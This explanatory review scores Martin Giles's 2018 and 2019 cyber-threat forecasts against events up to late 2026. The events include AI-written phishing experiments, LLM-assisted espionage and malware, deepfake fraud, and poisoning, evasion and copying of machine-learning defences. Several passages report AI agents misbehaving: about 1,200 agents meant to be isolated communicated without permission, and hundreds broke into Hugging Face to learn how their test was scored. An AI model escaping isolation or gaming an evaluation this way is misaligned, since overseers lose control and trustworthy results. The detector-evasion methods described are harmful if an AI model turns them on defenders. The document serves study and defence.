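# Martin Giles's cyber-threat forecasts for 2018 and 2019, and how they turned out

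## What the two lists said and how to judge them

The British journalist Martin Giles published a list of six cyber threats in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2018 and another list of five in January 2019. Three of the eleven concerned artificial intelligence (AI): hackers using it as a weapon, AI-generated fake video and audio, and attacks on the AI that security companies use for defence. Nearly nine years have passed since the first list and nearly eight since the second, long enough to check them against events.

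Giles joined *The Economist* as a finance correspondent in 1988, according to Talking Biz News, and spent about 25 years there on the editorial and business sides, ending as its technology correspondent in San Francisco. He moved to a venture capital firm in early 2015 before joining *MIT Technology Review* as San Francisco bureau chief, the post he held when he wrote the lists. He was later the first editorial director of In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for the US national security agencies. He now runs a technology policy programme at the Hoover Institution.

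The 2018 list came out on 2 January, according to Legal IT Insider's *Cloud computing a big target for ransomware in 2018, predicts MIT* (2018), which covered it the same day. Cybint's *Six Cyber Threats to Really Worry About in 2018* (2018) reprints that list in full, and CITI IO's *Five Emerging Cyber-Threats To Worry About In 2019* (2019) reprints the 2019 list in full. Cybint left out Giles's name, but a Spanish version from 15 January, Giles (2018), carries his byline.

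### The eleven entries

Most of the 2018 list was based on the news of 2017. Hackers had stolen data on almost half the US population from the credit agency Equifax. Ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until a ransom is paid, had hit Britain's National Health Service and FedEx. Other hackers had taken over computers to mine cryptocurrency. From these events Giles forecast more attacks of the same kind, or attacks on new kinds of target. He could point to no real attack for the AI entry, but reasoned that hackers were probably adopting the machine learning that defenders already used.

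A year later, Giles listed five newer threats that he thought security teams should watch for. He wrote that more mega-breaches and ransomware attacks were also coming in 2019, but he left them off the list as established risks, along with threats to web-connected consumer devices, power grids and transport.

| Year | Entry | What Giles warned of | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | More huge data breaches | Hackers go after companies that hold a lot of sensitive data, especially data brokers, which collect and sell personal information about people who are not their customers | "Will" |
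| 2018 | Ransomware in the cloud | Ransomware gangs target companies that store other firms' data, with small ones more exposed than Google, Amazon or IBM | "Will" for the targeting, "likely" for the weakness of small firms |
| 2018 | The weaponization of AI | An AI arms race begins. Hackers use AI for more spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored to the recipient) and for malicious software that fools security checks | "Will" for the arms race and the phishing, "likely" for the software |
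| 2018 | Cyber-physical attacks | More hacks hit power grids, transport and other infrastructure. Researchers and hackers find flaws in older planes, trains and ships | "Are going to" for the attacks, "likely" for the flaws |
| 2018 | Mining cryptocurrencies | Hackers hijack more computers to do the calculations that earn digital money, with possible harm to hospitals and airports | "Will", but of the hackers' temptation; "if" for hospitals and airports |
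| 2018 | Hacking elections (again!) | Attackers go for voter rolls, voting machines or counting software before the US midterms | "Risk" and "potential targets", with no statement that an attack will come |
| 2019 | AI-generated fake video and audio | Hackers use deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people or events, to back up phishing, move share prices or spread false news in elections | "Could" |
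| 2019 | Poisoning AI defenses | Hackers work out how a defender's AI model operates, or corrupt the data it learns from | "Could" |
| 2019 | Hacking smart contracts | Hackers exploit bugs in programs that move digital assets automatically once set conditions are met | Present tense: thefts were already happening |
| 2019 | Breaking encryption using quantum computers | A new type of computer cracks the codes that protect purchases and health records | "Could", and perhaps not for "some years" |
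| 2019 | Attacking from the computing cloud | Hackers break into firms that host data or run systems for others, and go on from there to the clients | "Already started", and "going to be" fast-growing |

In his first list, Giles mostly stated what would happen in 2018, while the second is mostly about what could happen at some point. But on the 2018 midterms, he wrote only that determined attackers had plenty of targets, not that anyone would hack the elections. And he was as firm about cloud attacks in 2019 as about anything on the first list.

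Giles included attacks on cloud companies in both lists. His 2018 concern was that hackers would hold customers' files for ransom, and in 2019 it was that they would use a cloud company to get into other organisations' systems. His example for 2019 was a case that security experts had named Cloudhopper. The US government had accused Chinese hackers of breaking into a managed service provider, a company that runs other organisations' computer systems remotely, and using it to reach 45 companies around the world.

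Giles gave some subjects less attention in the 2019 list than in the 2018 one. Attacks on the voting process had their own entry in 2018, but in 2019 he mentioned elections only as a place where deepfakes might spread false news. He dropped cryptocurrency mining on hijacked computers altogether. But he made stronger claims about AI. In the first list he wrote that machine-learning models could match humans at composing fake messages, and by the second he was writing that AI-generated phishing e-mails had already proved more effective than those written by humans.

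### The experts, and how the list became a prediction by MIT

Four of the five outside experts Giles quoted worked for, ran or financed companies that sold or were developing defences against the threats they described. Steve Grobman, who said that AI gave attackers a better return on their investment, was chief technology officer of the security company McAfee. Nate Fick, who expected AI in the wrong hands to produce the most sophisticated attacks, was chief executive of the security firm Endgame. Dawn Song, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, called for privacy technology inside smart-contract platforms, and her startup, Oasis Labs, was developing it. Chenxi Wang, who predicted that hackers would move from desktop computers to data centres, had founded Rain Capital, a cybersecurity venture capital firm. The fifth expert, Marc Goodman, author of the book *Future Crimes*,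 expected data brokers to become targets. Giles disclosed all these affiliations.

People who sell defences see many attacks, and their interest in the outcome does not make their forecasts wrong, but it does make agreement among them weaker evidence. McAfee issued its own predictions for 2018, which the Bangladeshi government security team BGD e-GOV CIRT reposted as *'McAfee Labs 2018 Threats Predictions Report' Previews 5 Cybersecurity Trends*. They predicted an arms race in machine learning and praised machine learning as a defence. McAfee drew them partly from the office of Grobman, its chief technology officer, so his quotation and his employer's report amount to one opinion about AI and hacking, though a reader who met them separately might have counted two.

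Trade publications then made the list seem more authoritative than it was by attributing its six threats to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Computer Weekly's *Ransomware to hit cloud computing in 2018, predicts MIT* did so in its opening lines, as did Legal IT Insider. FinTech Futures' *MIT warns of ransomware in the cloud and weaponised AI* credited "researchers at MIT". None of the three mentioned Giles. Computer Weekly also mixed in some of McAfee's predictions and changed one of Giles's. He had written that an AI arms race would emerge in 2018, but Computer Weekly said that it had emerged in 2017 and that MIT predicted attackers would use AI more widely in 2018.

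*Six Biggest Cybersecurity Threats For 2018* (Today's General Counsel, 2018) and Taylor (2018) correctly credited the magazine. The list was one journalist's judgement, with quotations from two experts, though anyone who read it in the other three outlets would have taken it for a research finding. Giles reported no survey or model behind either list and gave no probabilities.

### A test for the forecasts

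The test for each forecast is whether real attackers did what Giles predicted in the year he named, and whether it was more common than before. If a forecast fell short in its own year, the test is whether it came true later, up to late 2026.

The first two questions need separate answers because new attacks tend to start small. *A holistic and proactive approach to forecasting cyber threats* describes a cycle that begins with a launch phase, in which a few incidents appear over a short period. The attack then spreads as more attackers learn the method. After a peak, some attacks decline, while others adapt to the new defences and persist. A single case in 2019 could show that an attack had reached its launch phase, but it would be little help in judging whether companies in general had much to fear from it that year.

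"More huge data breaches" is a good forecast to try the questions on, because "more" can mean either further breaches or a greater number than last year. Suppose, for illustration, that breaches on the scale of Equifax occur at random at an average rate of three a year. The chance of at least one in any given year is then 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%, so on the first reading Giles was very likely to be right. The chance that a year brings more of them than the year before is only about 42%, so on the second reading he could easily have been wrong. But 42% is also his chance of being right by luck, with no change in the underlying danger. A one-year rise in rare events is therefore weak evidence that the danger has grown. It is stronger evidence for something like phishing, where the numbers are very large.

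Neither of Giles's lists contains a forecast as easy to prove wrong as one that WatchGuard, a security company, made for 2019. WatchGuard predicted that the average ransomware demand would rise by 6,500%, from $300 to $20,000. People might disagree about whose average to use, but an average of $5,000 would clearly have proved the forecast wrong. The closest Giles came was in narrower remarks within the entries, such as Goodman's about data brokers, which could turn out false even in a year with many breaches.

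A jump in reported breaches during 2018 may reflect more disclosure by companies rather than more hacking. Giles ended the 2018 list with the General Data Protection Regulation, the European privacy law that took effect on 25 May that year. It required companies to report a breach to regulators within 72 hours of discovering it or face steep fines. In *The fundamentals behind hacking, with MITTR's Martin Giles* (2019), an MIT Technology Review podcast from April 2019, he said that reports of breaches had increased massively since the law took effect, and he attributed the increase to the fines.

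Most entries warn about what hackers will do, so only real attacks count as confirmation, not proofs of concept in which researchers show that an attack is possible. Researchers' findings do count for the remark about planes, trains and ships, because Giles forecast that both researchers and hackers would find flaws in them.

The cautious wording of the 2019 list makes it harder to judge. A statement that something could happen stays true even if it never does, so most of the list could not be proved wrong if read literally. It seems fairer to go by the title, which presented these as threats to worry about in 2019, and ask whether the attacks came that year. Even so, the judgement should allow for the fact that Giles described the threats as emerging and said that quantum computers might be years from doing serious harm.

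Giles might also have objected to scoring his forecasts at all. On the podcast he said he had wanted companies to "think the unthinkable", and a danger can deserve a warning even if it has only a one-in-ten chance of happening. Some warnings also prevent what they describe. By January 2018, for example, US officials were already working to close the holes in their voting systems. A score can show how well Giles foresaw events, but not whether a security manager who read him in January was any safer by December, which is much harder to find out.

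Giles seems never to have assessed his own forecasts. He came closest in the podcast, where he was asked which of the five threats on his 2019 list posed the most immediate risk. He chose attacks on cloud computing, but did not return to the 2018 forecasts. He also appears not to have written a list for 2020, since his author page at MIT Technology Review shows no story after 24 September 2019.

Each of the eleven forecasts gets one of four verdicts. The verdict applies to the forecast's main claim, because several forecasts also contain narrower claims that turned out differently.

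- Borne out in the named year: real attackers did it in that year and, where Giles forecast an increase, it was also more common than the year before.
- Borne out later: the forecast fell short in its own year but came true by late 2026.
- Not borne out: it had still not come true by late 2026.
- Too vague to score: no plausible course of events could have proved it wrong. A safe forecast is not the same as a vague one. It can still be borne out, though its author earns little credit for it.

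## AI-written phishing and AI-assisted hacking

In his 2018 entry on AI, Giles forecast an arms race, more phishing, and malware (malicious software) that gets past security tools. He also wrote that machine-learning models could already match humans at writing fake messages, a claim that experiments from before January 2018 can test.

### SNAP_R and the evidence in January 2018

In 2016 Seymour and Tully, who worked for the security company ZeroFOX, described SNAP_R in *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*. The program ran spear-phishing campaigns on Twitter from start to finish. It first sorted users by how likely they seemed to respond and how valuable they would be as victims, using clues such as job titles and follower counts. It then found a topic each target often posted about and the hour when they were usually active. A neural network trained on tweets and phishing messages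 wrote a short post on the topic, and the program sent it with a link, which was harmless in the tests.

In a test of SNAP_R on 90 users, Seymour and Tully reported that between 30% and 66% of recipients clicked the link. The range is wide because software also visits links on Twitter, for instance to check them against blacklists, and every link in the test had at least one visit. In *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media*, Seymour and Tully (2018) explained that they could trace 30% to people using Twitter itself. Another 36% came from countries where such software was unlikely to be running. They gave comparison rates of 5% to 14% for mass phishing and 45% for spear phishing done by hand. SNAP_R clearly beat mass phishing, but it beat handcrafted messages only if its true click rate was above 45%, and the lower end of the range is the safer estimate.

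They also ran SNAP_R against a human for two hours. Gizmodo's *Hackers Have Already Started to Weaponize Artificial Intelligence* (2017) identified the human as Thomas Fox-Brewster, a journalist at *Forbes*.

| | SNAP_R | Fox-Brewster |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 819 | 129 |
| Clicks, at most | 275 | 49 |
| Clicks per 100 messages | 34 | 38 |

SNAP_R got 5.6 times as many clicks because it sent 6.3 times as many messages. The journalist, Fox-Brewster, got slightly more clicks per message, though a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in three. Gizmodo's claim that the AI had "a substantially better conversion rate" is wrong by its own numbers. Fox-Brewster sent messages prepared in advance for a particular group of users, which is not spear phishing in the full sense, so the contest did not compare the program with a person who had studied each target.

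On this evidence, Giles was roughly right in 2018 about tweets, and right that models could produce far more messages than people. It does not support his stronger claim in 2019 that AI-generated phishing e-mails had already proved more effective than human ones. He named no study. He may have had SNAP_R in mind, but it wrote tweets, and it beat its human rival only on the total number of successes. His own magazine, MIT Technology Review, had reported the result more carefully. In its article *This AI Will Craft Tweets That You'll Never Know Are Spam* (2016), Seymour said that the program came close to the roughly 40% success rate of handcrafted messages.

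E-mails were also harder to generate than tweets. Seymour and Tully chose Twitter partly because its users tolerated broken English. An earlier program, Honey-Phish, had used e-mail and got two responses to 41 messages. Mike Murray of the security company Lookout told MIT Technology Review that even Google's software for answering e-mails could suggest only one-sentence replies, so he doubted that he could generate a good phishing e-mail.

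### The missing attacks, 2018 to 2021

Many others shared Giles's expectation that criminals would use AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report from February 2018, predicted that AI would ease the trade-off between how many people an attacker can reach and how well each attack works. Gizmodo reported an informal poll at a July 2017 security conference in which 62% of respondents expected criminal hackers to use AI within a year.

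Evidence that attackers used AI in these ways in 2018 is hard to find. SearchSecurity (2018), introducing an interview with Tully, described attackers' use of AI as "still somewhat theoretical". The experts Gizmodo interviewed disagreed about whether it had begun. Brian Wallace of Cylance, a security firm that used machine learning to detect malware, said that hackers had been using AI as a weapon for some time, but the article gave no example. Staffan Truvé of Recorded Future, another security firm, thought hackers had little reason to use it while older methods still worked. Some criminals may have used AI unnoticed, since a phishing message seldom shows how it was written.

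A 2018 experiment suggests that SNAP_R might have disappointed them anyway. *Automating Cyber Attacks* (Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, 2020) reports that a researcher at the University of Copenhagen used the program to target politically active Twitter users before that year's US midterms. By the time Twitter suspended the account, 20% of recipients had clicked. That was a high rate for an automated campaign, but well below the 2016 result.

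For malware, the main evidence from 2018 was DeepLocker, a proof of concept built by IBM (2018). Security companies often run a suspicious program in a sandbox, an isolated system where they can watch what it does. Malware that recognises a sandbox can stay inactive, but analysts can usually find the instruction that tells it when to act. IBM built DeepLocker to show how AI could hide that instruction. Its researchers concealed ransomware in a video-conferencing application and trained a neural network to recognise one person's face. The network's response to that face supplied the key that unlocked the ransomware. For everyone else, and in a sandbox, the application behaved normally, and an analyst who examined the network would struggle to work out whose face unlocked the ransomware.

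DeepLocker is close to the malware Giles had described seven months earlier, which would be better at fooling sandboxes. But IBM said nobody had yet seen this kind of malware in real use. It added, without offering evidence, that it would not be surprised if attackers were already deploying it.

The next forecast, made in June 2019, had a deadline of the end of 2020. Asked how likely AI-powered attacks were, Adam Kujawa, director of Malwarebytes Labs, answered that "by the end of next year, we're very likely to see something". Warner (2019), who reported the remark in *Artificial Intelligence Is About to Make Ransomware Hack Attacks Even Scarier*, wrote that nobody had yet tried such an attack on a city or company. In November 2020, Buchanan and colleagues could report only that some analysts suspected Emotet, a large network of hijacked computers, of using machine learning to avoid researchers'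 traps. They did have a clear case of fraud with a cloned voice, but that involved a deepfake rather than malware.

Buchanan and colleagues wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University. They explained the shortage of cases much as Truvé did, saying that ordinary automation already met most attackers' needs, while machine learning required relevant data and was complicated to use. They expected this to change if the older methods stopped working or machine learning became more accessible.

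*Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser and Garriott, 2021), CSET's review of the defenders' side, weakens the idea that an arms race began in 2018. Defenders had commonly used machine learning for nearly 20 years, for example to filter spam. It had helped them keep up with a growing number of attacks but had not reduced that number. Musser and Garriott expected further gains to be incremental and foresaw no clear overall advantage for either side. But they thought text generation would help attackers more, because it would let them write fluent, personal messages in bulk.

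### Can AI match a human phisher?

After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, attackers no longer needed to collect data and train a network, which was the obstacle Buchanan and colleagues had identified. They could instead use large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can write and follow instructions. The results of the two most informative phishing experiments since then seem to conflict on how good the models are.

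Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people around universities. They told the participants to expect targeted marketing e-mails, without mentioning phishing, and divided them at random into four groups. In the group that received an ordinary scam message, 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% both for an e-mail written by human experts and for individual messages written by an AI tool that had searched the web for each person. In the fourth group, where a human could correct the AI's work, 56% clicked.

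In a far larger test in 2026, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent messages to about 7,700 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Their software searched the web for each e-mail address, summarised what it found about the person, chose a plausible sender and wrote the message. It could do this for only about half the staff, because the rest had no public information linked to their addresses.

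| Type of message | Sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a human | 100 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Generic, written by a human | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |

The two generic groups had a combined click rate of 3.9%. The AI-personalised figure is a share of messages sent, while the others are shares of messages delivered. As a share of messages delivered, it would be 10.4%, which makes little difference.

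AI matched human experts in one experiment and achieved less than half the human click rate in the other. Most of the difference probably comes from how the humans wrote their e-mails. In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, the experts wrote a single e-mail, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects, and sent it to their whole group, so the AI was competing with a good template. In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, a senior researcher with experience of phishing wrote to each of 100 people separately, after five minutes of research on each and with the same information that the AI had.

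The studies also used different AI models. Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o for the research and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the writing, both among the leading commercial models of 2024. Czybik and colleagues used small models that ran on their own hardware, reasoning that a careful criminal would avoid a company's servers. In a small side trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets than the small models did. People with the most material about them online were the least likely to click, apparently because the small models paraphrased the details until little personal information remained.

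The tie in Heiding and colleagues' study is also less exact than it looks, because with about 25 people in a group, the true click rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The German university had warned its staff about a phishing exercise, which partly explains its lower click rates. But the warning went to everyone, so it does not explain why human-written phishing did better than the AI-written kind.

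Neither experiment compares one of the best models of late 2026 with an expert who researches each victim. That comparison may matter less to criminals than speed and cost. In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, the human needed about seven minutes per message, while the software took about 45 seconds and cost roughly $0.03 per message. At those speeds, the human would get about two clicks an hour and the software, running on a single rented processor, about eight. As with SNAP_R, the software got fewer clicks per message but more overall.

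### AI in real attacks

Documented use of AI by attackers came well after Giles's lists. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in January 2025 that government-backed hackers, including an Iranian group, had used its Gemini model to help prepare phishing campaigns. In November 2025 it described malware that queries a language model while running. Russian military hackers had used one such program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. A language model generated the commands that it ran on the victim's computer. Another program, PROMPTFLUX, prompted Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Google judged that it was still in development and could not yet break into a victim's system.

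It is harder to say how much phishing AI has added. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI figures in which phishing complaints rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. But three of those four years passed before ChatGPT was widely available, and the figures do not separate AI-written messages from the rest.

Also in November 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reported a spying campaign that relied on an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers chose about 30 targets and got into a small number of them. They approved the main decisions, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work, so people still had to check its results. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a think tank's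 memo on the case, called it apparently the first publicly known example of AI carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets by itself. It also noted that outsiders did not know what damage the operation had done.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* by METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had been communicating on a message board without permission. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. The intrusion was real, but it differed from Giles's warning about hackers who use AI as a weapon because no criminal or government had ordered it.

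By the end of 2026, doubts about AI's ability to hack had mostly gone. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports tests of two OpenAI models on a hardened simulation of a company network. Both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were responding, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The simulation is a proof of concept, but together with the espionage case it makes wider criminal use easy to believe.

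### What defenders gained

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) also tested AI as a phishing filter in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, the journal version of the 2024 study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of 363 phishing messages, most of them AI-written. It raised no false alarms, but the set included only 18 legitimate messages. A filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate e-mail in ten, which is too many for office use, would still have about a 15% chance of letting all 18 through.

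The filters that organisations actually use may be much worse. The university's commercial filter flagged only one of the 3,949 phishing messages that Czybik and colleagues tested on it. They had to exempt their server from filtering to run the experiment, but this result suggests that filtering would have made almost no difference.

Assessments from 2025 that looked beyond phishing were more favourable to defenders. CNAS (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, judged that AI had on balance helped defenders so far, by letting them cover more ground and respond to attacks as they happened. It warned that this might not last, partly because rich attackers can spend heavily on a few valuable targets while defenders have to protect everything. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) found no single answer to whether AI would favour attackers or defenders.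 Both reports came out before the espionage campaign became public and before the models of 2026.

### Verdicts on the 2018 entry

The forecast of an arms race was borne out later. Defenders had long been using machine learning by 2018, but there is no documented case of hackers using it in response that year. By the end of 2025, government hackers were doing so, and defenders were using language models against them. The arms race was the entry's main claim, so the entry as a whole is also rated "borne out later".

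The claim that models could match humans at writing fake messages also proved right later. In January 2018 it was defensible for tweets but premature for e-mail. By 2026 AI could match a person at generic phishing, and the messages it wrote for individual victims could at least rival a good template. In the best available comparison, though, an expert writing to one victim at a time still did better than AI.

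The forecast that hackers would use AI for more phishing came true later, though the evidence for it is thinner. Google's cases show that attackers use AI models for phishing, and the low cost gives them a reason to send more. Nobody has shown how much of the growth in phishing is due to AI.

The forecast about malware barely qualifies as "borne out later". Attackers have used malware that relies on a language model, and someone has tried to make malware that rewrites itself to escape detection. No one has yet shown that AI has made malware better at fooling sandboxes outside a laboratory, though Giles had called this part of the forecast only likely.

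## Deepfakes, attacks on AI defences and the other new threats of 2019

A year after forecasting that hackers would use AI for phishing, Giles warned that they could support their phishing messages with deepfake video and audio. He also warned that deepfakes could be used to move share prices, spread false news in elections and raise tension between countries. In the text that CITI IO reprinted, he wrote that "anyone with a decent computer and a powerful graphics card" could now do what had once taken a film studio.

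Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfakes, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019. Of these, 96% were pornographic, a use Giles had left out of his forecast.

### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from someone he thought was the head of its German parent company. The caller told him to pay €220,000, about $243,000, to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he did. *The Wall Street Journal*, which reported the case that August, wrote that the fraudsters later asked for a second payment. By then the chief executive was suspicious, because a promised refund had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number.

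The claim that the fraudsters used AI came from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes. The victim had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the insurer, believed that the criminals had used commercial software, and found that one such product could copy his own voice convincingly. His test makes the theory plausible, but nobody has published a recording of the calls, and the caller may have been a good human mimic. Later writers have usually treated the use of AI as an established fact. Symantec, a security company, told the BBC in July 2019 that it had seen three similar frauds, but it did not release recordings either.

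The evidence is much better for a fraud at Arup, a British engineering firm. In January 2024 an employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer. The employee suspected phishing until joining a video call with what seemed to be several colleagues. All of them were fakes, which police believed the criminals had made from public footage. The employee sent HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, in 15 transfers, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Arup confirmed in May 2024 that the criminals had used fake voices and images. Giles had described almost exactly this tactic, in which a deepfake reinforces the instructions in a phishing message.

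Official figures do not show how much money deepfakes cost. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of about $893 million, or about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in losses reported to it that year. The AI figure covers more than deepfakes, and it depends on victims realising that the criminals used AI.

### Markets, elections and states

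On 22 May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on Twitter. One account that shared it had a paid verification badge and posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes. A fake can therefore move prices, but nobody has shown that the person who made this one traded on it. Giles's example was a video of a chief executive announcing a financial crisis. The nearest equivalent came in April 2024, when India's National Stock Exchange warned investors about deepfake videos of its chief executive recommending shares. It is unclear whether those videos moved any prices.

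The most notorious fake political video of 2019 was a recording of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, that someone had slowed down to make her seem drunk. Making it required no AI. A clear case of a deepfake aimed at voters came on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, when thousands of people received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the recording from a magician, who said it took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Giles had, if anything, been too cautious about cost. Biden won the primary easily, and any effect on turnout is unknown. Regulators fined Kramer $6 million, though a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

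Research on voters suggests that deepfakes add little to older kinds of deception. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2021), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, ran an experiment with 5,750 Americans. Nearly half of those who saw a deepfake of an invented scandal believed it, but text and audio versions of the same story were about as convincing. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, judged that half the examples had no deceptive intent and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. The Alan Turing Institute (2024), in *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, found no evidence that AI-generated falsehoods had measurably changed the result of that year's US presidential election. However, a small effect in a close race would be very hard to detect.

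As for tension between states, hackers put a deepfake on a Ukrainian news website in March 2022 that seemed to show President Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. It was crude, and he quickly denied it. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a doctored video of a Pakistani army spokesman admitting the loss of two jets drew hundreds of thousands of views, and some Indian news outlets repeated it. Both conflicts had already begun, so these fakes are little evidence of whether a deepfake could start one.

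In the week Giles's list came out, President Ali Bongo of Gabon, who had been ill abroad, gave a New Year address on video that was probably genuine but still caused trouble. Some opponents called it a deepfake, and soldiers attempted a coup a week later. Forensic tests found no clear sign of manipulation.

### Can software spot a deepfake?

Giles was unsure how well detection tools would work, and tests have justified his doubts. In 2020 the winner of Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge was about 83% accurate on a public set of clips, but only 65% accurate on clips the entrants had never seen.

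*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested deepfake detectors on material that circulated online in 2024, including 45 hours of video and 1,975 images. It scored them on how often they rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. Compared with older tests, the scores of leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial tools did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

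Even a much better detector would struggle to screen everything people post. Suppose one video in 1,000 is fake and a detector correctly classifies 90% of fakes and 90% of genuine videos. Among 1,000 videos, it would probably catch the fake but also flag about 100 genuine ones. It would be more useful for checking a single suspicious call, where the chance of a fake is already high.

### Three ways to attack an AI defence

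Giles's entry on AI defences treats two attacks as one: finding out how a defender's model works, and poisoning, which means corrupting the model's training data. The entry leaves out evasion, in which the attacker alters a malicious file so that a trained model classifies it as safe.

A simple classifier can show how they differ. Musser and Garriott explain that early spam filters calculated, for each word, the probability that a message containing it was spam, and then combined those probabilities into a risk score. Suppose a malware detector does the same with features of files. Its training data include 1,000 files with a command that deletes backups, and analysts have labelled 900 of them malicious and 100 safe. The detector gives a new file with that command a risk of 90%, and it blocks any file scoring above 80%.

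- Poisoning: the attacker switches 150 of the 900 "malicious" labels to "safe". The risk falls to 750 in 1,000, or 75%, and the new file gets through. If the whole training set has 100,000 files, the attacker has changed only 0.15% of the labels.
- Evasion: the attacker leaves the detector alone and adds some text from a video game to the file. If that text by itself suggests a risk of 10%, and the detector treats the two features as independent, the combined risk is (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), or 50%.
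- Copying: the attacker submits many test files, records the detector's answers and trains a second model to give the same ones. The copy is then a safe place to try out disguises.

Giles suggested that hackers could use a generative adversarial network (GAN), two neural networks trained against each other, to do the guessing. He had profiled the inventor of GANs, Ian Goodfellow, in *The GANfather* (2018). In the malware version, one network learns to imitate the defender's detector while the other disguises malicious files to evade it. Musser and Garriott cite academic examples from 2017 onwards.

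An attacker may be able to poison a detector without breaking into a security company. The Japan Times' *next cybersecurity crisis* (2022) explains that even the largest firms can collect and label only a limited number of malware samples, so they add samples from other sources, some of them from the public. The article compares the risk to hackers labelling photos of sloths as cats and sending them to an open database of house pets.

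### What the forecast kept from August 2018

Giles had written about evasion five months earlier in *AI for Cybersecurity Is a Hot New Thing—and a Dangerous Gamble*, which MIT Technology Review published on 11 August 2018. Its summary, which also appears without his name in CDSA's *AI for Cybersecurity is a Hot New Thing*, covers tampering with training data and avoiding the warning signs that algorithms look for.

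His label-switching example seems to come from Raffael Marty of the security firm Forcepoint, whose talk at that month's Black Hat conference, *AI & ML in Cybersecurity* (2018), covered why algorithms are dangerous. Griffin (2018), in *Hackers use data science to evade state of the art AI cybersecurity*, reported Marty's warnings at the conference that hackers with access to a security firm's systems could relabel malware as clean code, or work out which features gave their malware away and remove them. Microsoft's speakers recommended using several algorithms with different training data, so that if hackers compromised one, the others would expose it.

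In the January list, Giles kept the switched labels, added GANs and left out the removal of telltale features, which was the easier attack. A researcher at Endgame, the company whose chief executive Giles quoted in the entry, had told eWeek in 2017 that this attack worked on the company's own model, which could classify a malicious file as benign after a few subtle changes. McAfee had also already forecast that attackers would probe and copy defenders' models in 2018, as Datanami (2017) reported.

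### Attacks on AI defences since 2019

In July 2019 researchers at Skylight Cyber evaded Cylance's antivirus software by studying how it worked and then adding text from a video game to malicious files. MITRE, a US non-profit that records attacks on AI, calls the text a universal bypass because the same text worked on different files. In Skylight's larger test, close to 90% of 384 malicious files got through.

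In another case from 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security copied Proofpoint's e-mail filter. The filter gave each message scores that outsiders could read, and the researchers collected these scores and trained their copy on them. They then used the copy to learn how to write malicious e-mails that the real filter would pass. This is the closest match to Giles's warning about guessing, although the researchers did not use a GAN. Like the Cylance bypass, it was a proof of concept.

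The VirusTotal case, which MITRE dates to 2020, is an example of poisoning. People upload suspicious files to VirusTotal, a website that scans them with many antivirus products, and security companies learn from the samples. McAfee's researchers noticed a sudden rise in reports of one type of ransomware. Someone had used a program to produce many variants of a single file and uploaded them within a short time. According to an earlier version of the record, preserved in Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, several companies classified the variants as ransomware although most would not run.

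Giles feared that poisoned models would pass malware as safe, but here they learned to flag junk as dangerous. Nobody knows who did it or why. MITRE lists the case as an incident rather than an exercise, but that doesn't prove malice, because it uses the same label for a security hole that researchers found at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company.

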